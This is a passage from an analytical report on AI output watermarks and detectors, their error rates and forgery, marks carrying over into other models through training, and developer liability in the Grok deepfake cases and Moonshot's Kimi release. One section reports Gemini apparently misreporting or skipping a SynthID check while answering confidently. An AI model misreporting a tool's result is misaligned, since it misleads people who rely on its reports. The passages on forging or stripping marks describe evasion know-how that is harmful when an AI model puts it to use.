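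A hit is therefore more reliable when it comes from a fact-checker's search than from an automatic scan, because she checks pictures that already look wrong in some way. If half of the pictures she checks carry the mark, the odds that a hit is correct are 900 to 1.

A platform that scans everything could use a stricter threshold. If that lowered the false positive rate to 0.001% and the detection rate to 80%, a scan of 10 million pictures, 0.05% of them marked, would find 4,000 marked pictures and wrongly flag about 100 others. About 98% of the flagged pictures would be marked, but the platform would miss 1,000 marked pictures instead of 500. This seems a good tradeoff for labelling posts automatically.

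Failing to detect a mark is much weaker evidence than detecting one. With the original detector, a negative result reduces the odds that an output is marked by only about a factor of ten, and only for the marks that the detector looks for.

Google publishes no error rates for its portal, but it acknowledges that in very rare cases the system detects a mark where there is none. It reports about a million verification requests a day across its tools. If half of those files had no mark and the false positive rate were 0.1%, the tools would wrongly flag 500 files a day, which could include photographers' pictures.

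Text detectors make more mistakes. According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), OpenAI's detector, set to a target false positive rate of 1%, found about 80% of marked psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400. Detection was substantially worse on mathematical text. Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, 500 of which carry the mark. At these rates, the detector would find about 400 of them and wrongly flag about 95 others, so nearly one in five flagged passages would be a mistake. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published nothing on its detector's errors, which a teacher or editor needs to know about before relying on a flag.

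### Three answers about one picture

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. To find out whether someone had altered the White House version with Google's AI, reporters followed Google's instructions and asked its Gemini chatbot to check for SynthID, as The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* recounts.

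The Intercept's reporters uploaded the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's picture to Gemini. It answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the first two, and that Noem's seemed to be the original. A few hours after The Intercept published this result, Google said it couldn't reproduce it, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture authentic, and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although the reporters had asked about the version in which she is crying. On a third try, less than an hour later, Gemini said SynthID showed that the White House picture was not made with Google's AI.

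Other evidence supported the conclusion that somebody had doctored the picture. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said she hadn't cried, and the White House responded that "the memes will continue". But Google never explained the discrepancy between its checks, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the first had falsely detected a mark or the third had missed a real one.

Another possible explanation is that the chatbot was at fault, not the detector. When the feature launched, Richardson wrote that Gemini would check for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning". The second answer, at least, seems to have come from the reasoning alone. A language model can misreport a detector's result or fail to run the detector, and the user sees only a confident paragraph. The portal that opened in October gives only two results, detected or not detected, which removes this source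 of error.

The reporters had also not kept the exact wording of their first question, which made it harder to investigate what had happened. The Transparency Code, published five months later, addresses this quite well. Signatories' detectors must indicate, where feasible, whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, users must be able to download a signed record of the result with the time and a hash of the file. With such a record, The Intercept could have proved what the detector reported about a given file.

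### What a hit leaves out

If a detector correctly flagged the picture of the flooded station, a fact-checker in country B would learn that AI was involved, but not who asked for the picture or in which country. Anthropic left such information out of its text mark, and OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

OpenAI's text mark happens to give a clue about where the user was. The company is adding it to ChatGPT's text only for eligible users in the EU, though customers elsewhere who build on its models can turn it on. Finding the mark therefore suggests that the user was in the EU or that an app maker had opted in. But an essay that ChatGPT writes for a customer in Toronto can reach a Berlin magazine unmarked. Anthropic avoids this gap by marking its text worldwide.

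A hit also doesn't show whether AI created a file or only edited it. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a hit from its tools means that AI created or edited all or part of the file. A real photo of a flood therefore gets the same result as an invented one if the photographer used Google's software to remove a lamp post. For video and audio, the portal shows which segments carry the mark, so a viewer can see when AI was used in only ten seconds of a film. The Transparency Code allows detectors to report how much of the content AI changed, but doesn't require it.

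The same goes for text, as the student's translated essay showed. Axios pointed out that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy or translate a press release might add an AI signature to it.

### Naming the account

A provider could trace the picture of the flooded station to a customer's account by putting an account number in the watermark or by keeping a log of its outputs. The two methods fail in different ways.

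Numbering 100 million accounts takes 27 bits, and about three-quarters of all 27-bit numbers would then belong to a customer. If cropping or compression flips one bit, the detector reads a different number, and the provider could accuse the wrong customer. With 64 bits, so few of the possible numbers would be in use that a damaged one would almost never match another customer. But a longer number leaves less room to repeat it within the picture, so the detector would fail to identify an account for more pictures.

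For text, a provider could give each account its own key and test a suspicious passage against all of them. With 100 million accounts, about 100,000 innocent ones would match at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To make even one wrong match unlikely, the provider would need a rate of around one in ten billion. With the simple green-list mark, a typical passage with 65% green words would have to be about 450 words long to meet that rate. The 200-word article in the earlier example would be far too short.

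Logs avoid these problems if the text hasn't changed, but they work poorly if it has been translated or thoroughly rewritten. They also work poorly for short answers, since thousands of people may have received the same sentence about the capital of France. A log is useless once the provider has deleted it. The Transparency Code treats logging and fingerprinting as supplements that can't replace marks, and says it should not be read as imposing a general duty to monitor or keep users' prompts.

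Either method identifies an account, but not necessarily the person using it. The account may belong to an app maker or, as with the fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February, to a reseller who gave false details. Unlike most honest users, someone who plans to misuse an output has good reason to use such an account.

The loss of privacy therefore falls mostly on honest users. Suppose a nurse has a chatbot improve the English in an anonymous letter to a newspaper about her hospital. If the wording carried a mark encoding her account number, anyone who could read the mark could link the letter to everything else she had written with the chatbot, and a court could order the provider to name her. She couldn't remove the mark after sending the letter. A log stays with the provider, which can delete it. But it contains the whole letter, along with other users' text, so a single break-in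 or court order could expose far more.

For providers that need to trace serious abuse, logs with short retention periods seem better than marks in the output, because a mark keeps identifying the author for as long as copies exist. A provider can also keep nothing that links outputs to accounts, but it will then sometimes be unable to help the police.

### Forged marks

The calculations so far assume that only the provider can add its mark. If other people can add it too, a detector may flag a genuine photograph because someone deliberately marked it.

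Suppose a hundred genuine photographs of police violence are circulating in country B, and the police add a forged mark to thirty of them. If the detector finds 90% of the forged marks, its false positive rate for these photographs rises from 0.1% to about 27%. A hit then multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by little more than 3, instead of 900. Thirty forgeries hardly affect the network's statistics for 10 million uploads, but they make the detector far less useful for the disputed pictures. Officials could also dismiss a correct hit on their own fake by saying that someone might have forged the mark.

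The easiest way to forge a marked picture requires no skill. Someone can upload a genuine photograph to an AI editor that adds SynthID and ask it to brighten the sky. The editor adds a real mark, and the detector correctly identifies the picture as AI-edited. Gowal and colleagues' safeguard, which also requires a match with a stored fingerprint, wouldn't help because the company's own software made the file. The best defence is often an older copy without the edit, such as Noem's post in the Levy Armstrong case.

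Text is harder to forge this way. If somebody asks Claude to repeat a rival's article word for word, Claude has no choice of words, so the copy carries practically no mark. The forger has to have Claude reword the article, and the rival can then show that the wording differs from the original.

A leaked key makes forgery easy for text too. Hof notes that after a leak, unmarked content might still have come from the provider's model, and marked content might be a person's work that someone has altered. The provider can switch to a new key for future outputs, but billions of old ones carry the old mark. Under the Transparency Code, any replacement detector must still find previously marked content. The provider can't recognise its old outputs without accepting the old key, which means accepting forgeries as well. Fingerprints stored before the leak would help, though most providers have no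 duty to keep them.

Regulators are paying attention to forgery. Signatories have to test whether their detectors can identify marks that have been copied or tampered with, and in a May study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) defined reliability to include how hard a mark is to learn and forge. Because resistance to forgery conflicts with robustness, this definition could favor different designs than a test of robustness alone would.

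### Marks that pass into other models

Outputs can also end up in the training data of another company's model, and their watermark sometimes carries over. With a green-list watermark, for example, the secret key might always make "overcast" green after "and". Marked text then contains "and overcast" slightly more often than ordinary writing does. A model trained on enough marked text learns this and similar patterns, so it favours green words itself, even though its developer has never seen the key.

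Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that, when a model's weights were open, they could detect that it had been trained on marked text even if only 5% of its training text carried the mark. The probability of getting such a result by chance was less than one in 100,000.

The test works because the first provider can collect as much of the suspect model's text as it likes. Suppose the habit is so weak that only 51% of the model's words are green. In a 200-word answer, that means 102 green words instead of 100, which proves nothing. In 100,000 words, it means 51,000 instead of 50,000, a z-score of 6.3, which chance would almost never produce. As in an ordinary check, the provider must count each repeated word pair only once. Google's text mark should pass less easily into another model, because it depends on the previous four tokens, and any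 particular group of four is much rarer in training data than a single word.

*Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026), published in June by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested how long image watermarks last when each model trains on the previous one's outputs. It combined weak signals from many images into one statistical test. One kind of watermark remained highly detectable in later generations even when marked images made up only 1% of the training data. The others faded severely and eventually disappeared. Whether a provider can trace its images through other companies' models therefore depends a great deal on which watermark it chose, and a watermark that survives cropping won't necessarily survive training.

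A lasting trace also has a drawback. If a model learned another company's mark strongly enough to reproduce it in single images, a detector would wrongly attribute the model's images to that company. The CISPA researchers' method finds a much weaker effect, with traces detected across many images, but anyone who relies on a detection in a single image has reason to watch for the stronger one.

A trace also doesn't show how marked outputs got into a model's training data. Many marked images and videos are on public websites where developers collect data, so they could make up 1% of a company's training data by accident. To show that a competitor deliberately copied its model, a provider would need other evidence, such as account records. It would also have to persuade a court without publishing its key, perhaps by letting an independent expert run the test.

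The test probably comes too late for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says Chinese companies obtained from Claude, because Anthropic announced its text mark six months after it reported them. Even now, the mark would be weak in code, which was among the things those companies wanted most, because code leaves a model few free choices. Anthropic's decision to mark its text worldwide does help, because a competitor's accounts receive marked text wherever they appear to be. A company that copied ChatGPT through accounts outside the EU would by default receive unmarked text.

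## Holding developers responsible for the use of outputs

Output-based accountability makes developers responsible for how and where people use their models' outputs. A provider that finds its own mark on a file knows that its model was involved, but not what people then did with the file. The approach assumes that somebody can attribute the output to a particular model, that the developer can know where people will use it, and that the developer could have prevented the use. If these assumptions are false, a fine may punish the wrong company, or one that could not have prevented the use.

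The strength of the arguments about developers' responsibility depends on the harm. It is very different for a sexual deepfake, a chatbot's bad medical advice and a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent.

### A deepfake, a wrong dose and a break-in

Suppose a man asks a hosted image generator to undress his colleague in a photograph. It is usually easy to tell which generator made the picture, and with Grok it was obvious because its own account posted such pictures on X.

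The place of use is harder to determine, because it could mean where the man is, where his colleague lives or where people see the picture. The provider can only estimate where the man is. Offlimits (2026), which brought the Amsterdam case against xAI, reads the order as a worldwide ban, because Grok doesn't check where the person in the picture lives. The developer doesn't need to know the place here, because the request itself usually shows what is wrong with it, so the developer can refuse it for everyone. A few harmless requests will look the same, such as one from a swimwear photographer whose model has agreed, but refusing those does little damage.

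Suppose a patient in country A asks a chatbot how much of a heart drug to take. She posts the answer on a forum, and a reader in country B follows it and ends up in hospital. A text watermark can't be detected reliably in a fifty-word answer, and translation would probably erase it. Even if the watermark survived, it wouldn't show whether the patient had mistyped 5 milligrams as 50. The provider can estimate where she was when she asked, but it has no information about the reader. The dose may also have been right for her but dangerous for him. To prevent the harm, the provider would have to refuse all questions about doses, including those it answers correctly.

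All three assumptions fail for the reader but hold much better for the patient, because her account contains the conversation and the provider can test how often its model gets doses wrong. A duty towards people who ask a chatbot for advice is therefore easier to justify than one towards everyone who later reads the answer.

A cyberattack doesn't require any marked output to circulate. If an attacker uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, the agent's outputs are commands, such as a scan for open connections or a login attempt. The hospital's records may show the commands, but a person or an ordinary script could have sent the same ones. The European Commission's guidelines don't require providers to mark source code or an agent's actions in a browser, and it's hard to see how a login attempt could be marked.

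When a model is used to attack a computer system, attribution depends on the provider's own records, which Anthropic says it used to trace the accounts that were copying Claude. The provider may know more about where the output is used than it would with a picture, because the commands often include the target's address. The address may not show which country the victim is in, though, because a Dutch hospital may keep its data on a server in Ireland. The provider can refuse the request or close the account. But a security firm that the hospital has hired to test its defences will send the same commands, so the provider has to find out who has permission.

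#### How attackers get their models

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It attributed attackers' falling costs largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. The frameworks let AI agents carry out attacks, but their developers originally intended them for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission.

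Developers cannot identify attackers who reach their models through a reseller, because those attackers use somebody else's account, or attackers who run open models, because that requires no account.

The NCSC also noted that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get. This makes it harder to assign blame. If an agent breaks into a hospital through a flaw that the hospital could have fixed a year earlier, the developer has made an existing kind of attack cheaper and faster. That still matters because cheaper attacks lead to more attacks, but a court would have to divide responsibility for the damage among the developer, the attacker and the hospital.

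### Open-weight models

All three assumptions fail when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who runs the model can leave out the software that adds a text watermark. A developer can instead train a watermark into the weights, but a user may gradually remove it by training the model further. Attribution then depends on users leaving the watermark in place.

The developer also has no user accounts to close or IP addresses to look up. When it learns that people are misusing the model, it can take the files off its website or publish a safer version, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

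A law that held developers responsible for every use of an open-weight model would in practice forbid them to publish one, because they would have no way to limit their liability. But exempting them completely would give people who plan to misuse a model a good reason to choose an open one. The EU AI Act leaves the marking of outputs as AI-generated to the companies that turn open-source models into apps, but an attacker who runs the model on a rented server has no customers and won't mark anything.

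#### What Moonshot left out of Kimi

An open-weight developer can still decide what its model learns before publication. In October 2026, Moonshot, one of the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the text the model learned from and from its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. It then tested the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), roughly "so as not to arm hackers".

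The filtered model therefore failed about twice as often, in 19% of cases instead of 9.5%, but it still succeeded in 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filter removed 9.5 points of the new model's 57.5-point gain over its predecessor, or about a sixth, so an attacker would still prefer the new model.

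Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, may partly explain this. He notes that the model builds on the same base as its predecessor, which was also open, and differs mainly in its later training. Leaving attack material out of that training can keep a model from practising attacks, but it can't remove knowledge already in the base model. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, since a model that is good at finding bugs to fix them is partway to exploiting them. Moonshot wanted to preserve the model's general coding ability.

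Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that push the limit of what any AI can do in cyberattacks. This promise is weaker than it may sound, because it compares the model with the strongest one available anywhere instead of with Moonshot's own last release. Whenever a rival publishes a model that is better at hacking, the standard lets Moonshot publish a better one too. The standard has some merit, since withholding an ability that attackers already have elsewhere protects few people. Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software for flaws.

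Someone with suitable data can retrain the published weights on what Moonshot filtered out, but the filter is still one of the few safeguards that doesn't depend on knowing who uses the model or where. According to InternetUA, China had proposed export controls the week before, including a ban on exporting AI technology that generates or mutates malware. Published weights reach every country at once, so such a control would have to apply before publication.

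### Grok before courts and regulators

Grok met the assumptions much better than Kimi could. Its developer ran the model on its own servers and saw the requests, and the results often appeared on a social network under the same owner. If output-based accountability works anywhere, it should work here. These were the results by early December 2026:

| Who acted | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | Urgent lawsuit by Offlimits | Ban in March, with a penalty of up to €10 million for each company |
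| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Federal privacy law | Found violations in June, but could only make recommendations |
| Ofcom | Britain's Online Safety Act | Opened in January, no decision |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened in January, no decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Sued in November, no judgment |

According to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026), the Dutch order was the first binding injunction from a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexualised images. Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were too slow, and the table suggests they were.

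The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* reports that X and Grok had pointed to their terms of service and safeguards. But according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law for the Council of Europe, the court barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people can still exploit it to make illegal content. If the order is taken literally, one successful bypass would break it. The penalty of €100,000 a day is capped at €10 million, however, so after 100 days a company pays nothing more for continuing.

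Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, can't fine a company or compel it to comply, and has asked for both powers. He opened two complaints against X and xAI on 15 January, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) (PIPEDA is the federal privacy law for businesses). In June he concluded that Grok's safeguards were still inadequate and recommended that X suspend it until they improved. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the companies rejected the findings, saying they had removed illegal content and limited what Grok could do.

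Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the Canadian finding to mean that organisations may remain accountable for harmful or foreseeable misuse of their AI systems. Foreseeability is easier to show than the three assumptions. A regulator doesn't have to trace where an image was used if anyone offering a tool that edits strangers' photographs could have predicted that some people would misuse it.

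The British investigation has moved slowly, partly because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with one another or find through a search. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally doesn't cover images a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Pornographic images are an exception, and services that generate them must check users' ages. The investigation therefore doesn't include the standalone Grok.

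The investigation has had one result, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom found that some age-restricted pornography on X was open to accounts that hadn't proved their age, and X fixed this immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If Ofcom decides X broke its duties on illegal content, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

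Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the EU's Digital Services Act mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The European Commission's case could settle whether a platform may leave a built-in service out of these reports.

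The American lawsuits, brought by the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, rest on a different theory. They target several Musk companies, including SpaceX and its AI subsidiary SpaceXSI, over how the companies designed and launched Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

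If a court accepts the states' argument, a developer could be liable for what it promised and what it built, even if nobody can say where a particular picture ended up. This suits the facts better than output-based accountability. None of the cases in the table needed a watermark, because reporters and campaigners could show what Grok did by prompting it. But all of these cases concern a hosted model and a harm the developer could recognise when the request arrived, so they would be little help to the hospital or to the man who took the wrong dose.

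### The case for making developers answer

One argument for holding developers responsible is that it encourages measures that help people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. If Google had not marked its pictures, fact-checkers would have had a harder time debunking the fake McConnell photograph, and platforms would have less to base their labels on. Without a duty to mark outputs, a developer might not do so, because it gains little and most of the benefit goes to strangers who see them later.

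Liability can also change a company's incentives. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that Grok's makers removed standard safeguards to win users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If he is right, the company gained users by allowing harm, and only legal penalties could offset that gain. X announced its stricter measures two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Newspapers and several governments were also pressing X that week, so the timing doesn't prove that Ofcom caused the change. But it's hard to believe that X would have acted as fast if nobody could have punished it.

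The best argument, I think many regulators would agree, is that a duty can require reasonable effort instead of success.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures against illegal content. Suppose users send an image generator 50 million requests a month, and one in a thousand, or 50,000, is an attempt to undress a real person. A filter that stops 99% of these attempts lets 500 through, while one that stops half lets 25,000 through. A rule against letting any through would find both developers in violation, whereas a proportionality standard could distinguish between them.

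Under a rule about effort, a regulator can distinguish between developers by checking their records for which prompts they tested, whether their safeguards covered every app, and how quickly they fixed failures. xAI would have had trouble with such a check, since its safeguards apparently didn't cover the standalone app. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, or around 30 to 40 million per team member.

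Developers may produce paperwork instead of making a real effort. X concluded in its report on child abuse material that it was managing the risk, and a regulator that checked only whether the report existed would have been satisfied.

### The case against

Critics mainly complain that the burden falls on the wrong people. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that Europe's marking rules target a threat that never really materialised and will most hurt the people who benefit most from AI. A watermark shows only whether someone used AI "at all", not how they used it. Masnick uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and he expects people who dislike AI to use detectors to accuse writers like him of cheating.

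His worry about false accusations is well founded, since a detector can't distinguish an essay that AI translated from one it wrote. Saying that hostile readers now have a detector is somewhat premature, because Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved organisations use theirs. But these organisations include universities, whose accusations do the most damage.

Masnick's claim that deepfakes aren't much of a problem is harder to accept after Grok produced millions of sexualised images. But he is thinking of deepfakes that deceive voters, and the Grok case partly supports him on that narrower point. Much of the harm from AI images doesn't come from deception. The women in Grok's pictures suffered whether or not viewers knew the pictures were fake, so marking every one as AI-generated would have done little to help.

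Masnick also doubts Anthropic's explanation that it has no durable way to limit its watermark to the EU, since websites commonly block visitors by location. OpenAI has since shown that a company can do it, although unmarked text can still reach Europe from elsewhere. Masnick would probably accept that limitation, unlike a regulator who cares where people read the text.

Marking content as genuine can also give people false confidence in it, Ziv (2026) warns in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*.

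Another objection to tying liability to the place of use is that a developer that can't tell where people will use an output can protect itself only by following the strictest country's rules everywhere. The Amsterdam order has this effect, since a user in Brazil loses a function because of a Dutch judge's decision. That function makes fake nude images of strangers, and few people will miss it. But if a government that forbids insulting its president could fine developers for satire that its citizens see, developers would have to withhold that satire from users in Canada too. Worldwide refusal is therefore a good answer only if the law covers harms that nearly every country condemns, not ones that countries legitimately disagree about.

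### Four other places for the duty

Instead of making the developer answer for outputs after the fact, a law could require it to check its customers or test its models, or it could put the duty on platforms or on the person who misuses the output. How much each would help depends on the harm:

| Duty | Sexual deepfake | Harmful advice | Attack with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access checks | Little, since offenders often look like ordinary customers | Little, since most people who ask are honest | Some, for hosted models |
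| Testing before release | A lot | Some, by measuring how often the model is wrong | Some, at a cost to defenders |
| Platforms | A lot, once someone posts the picture | Some, for public posts | None, since nothing has to circulate |
| The person who misuses the output | Some, if the police can find them | Little, since often nobody meant harm | Little, if the attacker is abroad |

Access checks make most sense where a few customers could do great damage. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 to trusted partners is an example, and a provider could also ask a security firm to prove that the hospital has hired it. But the resellers that the NCSC mentioned can pass a check and then sell access to people who couldn't. Stricter checks also mean that other customers have to provide more documents, and access checks don't work for models that people can download.

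Of the four, only testing before release covers open-weight models while their developer still controls them. A regulator could require a developer to measure what a model can do, reduce its dangerous abilities and publish the scores, much as Moonshot did. But testers find only the problems they look for, and X and xAI hadn't tried prompts that mentioned a child's age. A score of 81% also isn't enough for a regulator to decide whether to allow a release. Somebody has to set a limit, and one strict enough to stop attackers would deprive defenders of the same help.

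Platforms can act on a picture without knowing which model made it, even if it came from an open-weight model with its identifying marks switched off. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures take effect only after someone has made the picture, and they do little in private messages or on small sites that don't comply with regulators. A platform that also owns the model has a further reason to ignore the problem, as X's omission of Grok from its risk reports suggests.

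Making the person who misuses an output legally responsible puts the blame where most people would put it. According to Ofcom, it has been a crime in Britain since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Developers like this approach too. SpaceXSI wants the authorities to prosecute people who try to make such material, and in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

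The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute for 11 days. No court system could deal with all the users responsible one at a time, but the developer could have stopped most of the images with one change to its software.

European law already shifts some responsibility to users who misuse outputs in good faith. If a company publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest, it must label the text unless a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The provider's invisible mark probably doesn't satisfy that duty, according to the US law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The rule would help the reader of a health magazine that printed the wrong dose, because the magazine would have to label the article or take legal responsibility for it. It wouldn't help the reader of the forum, because the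 patient posted the answer there as a private person.

Either kind of user can be held responsible only if someone can identify them. A provider that wants to pass responsibility to its customers therefore has to know who they are and keep records of their requests, including the nurse's request for help with her anonymous letter.
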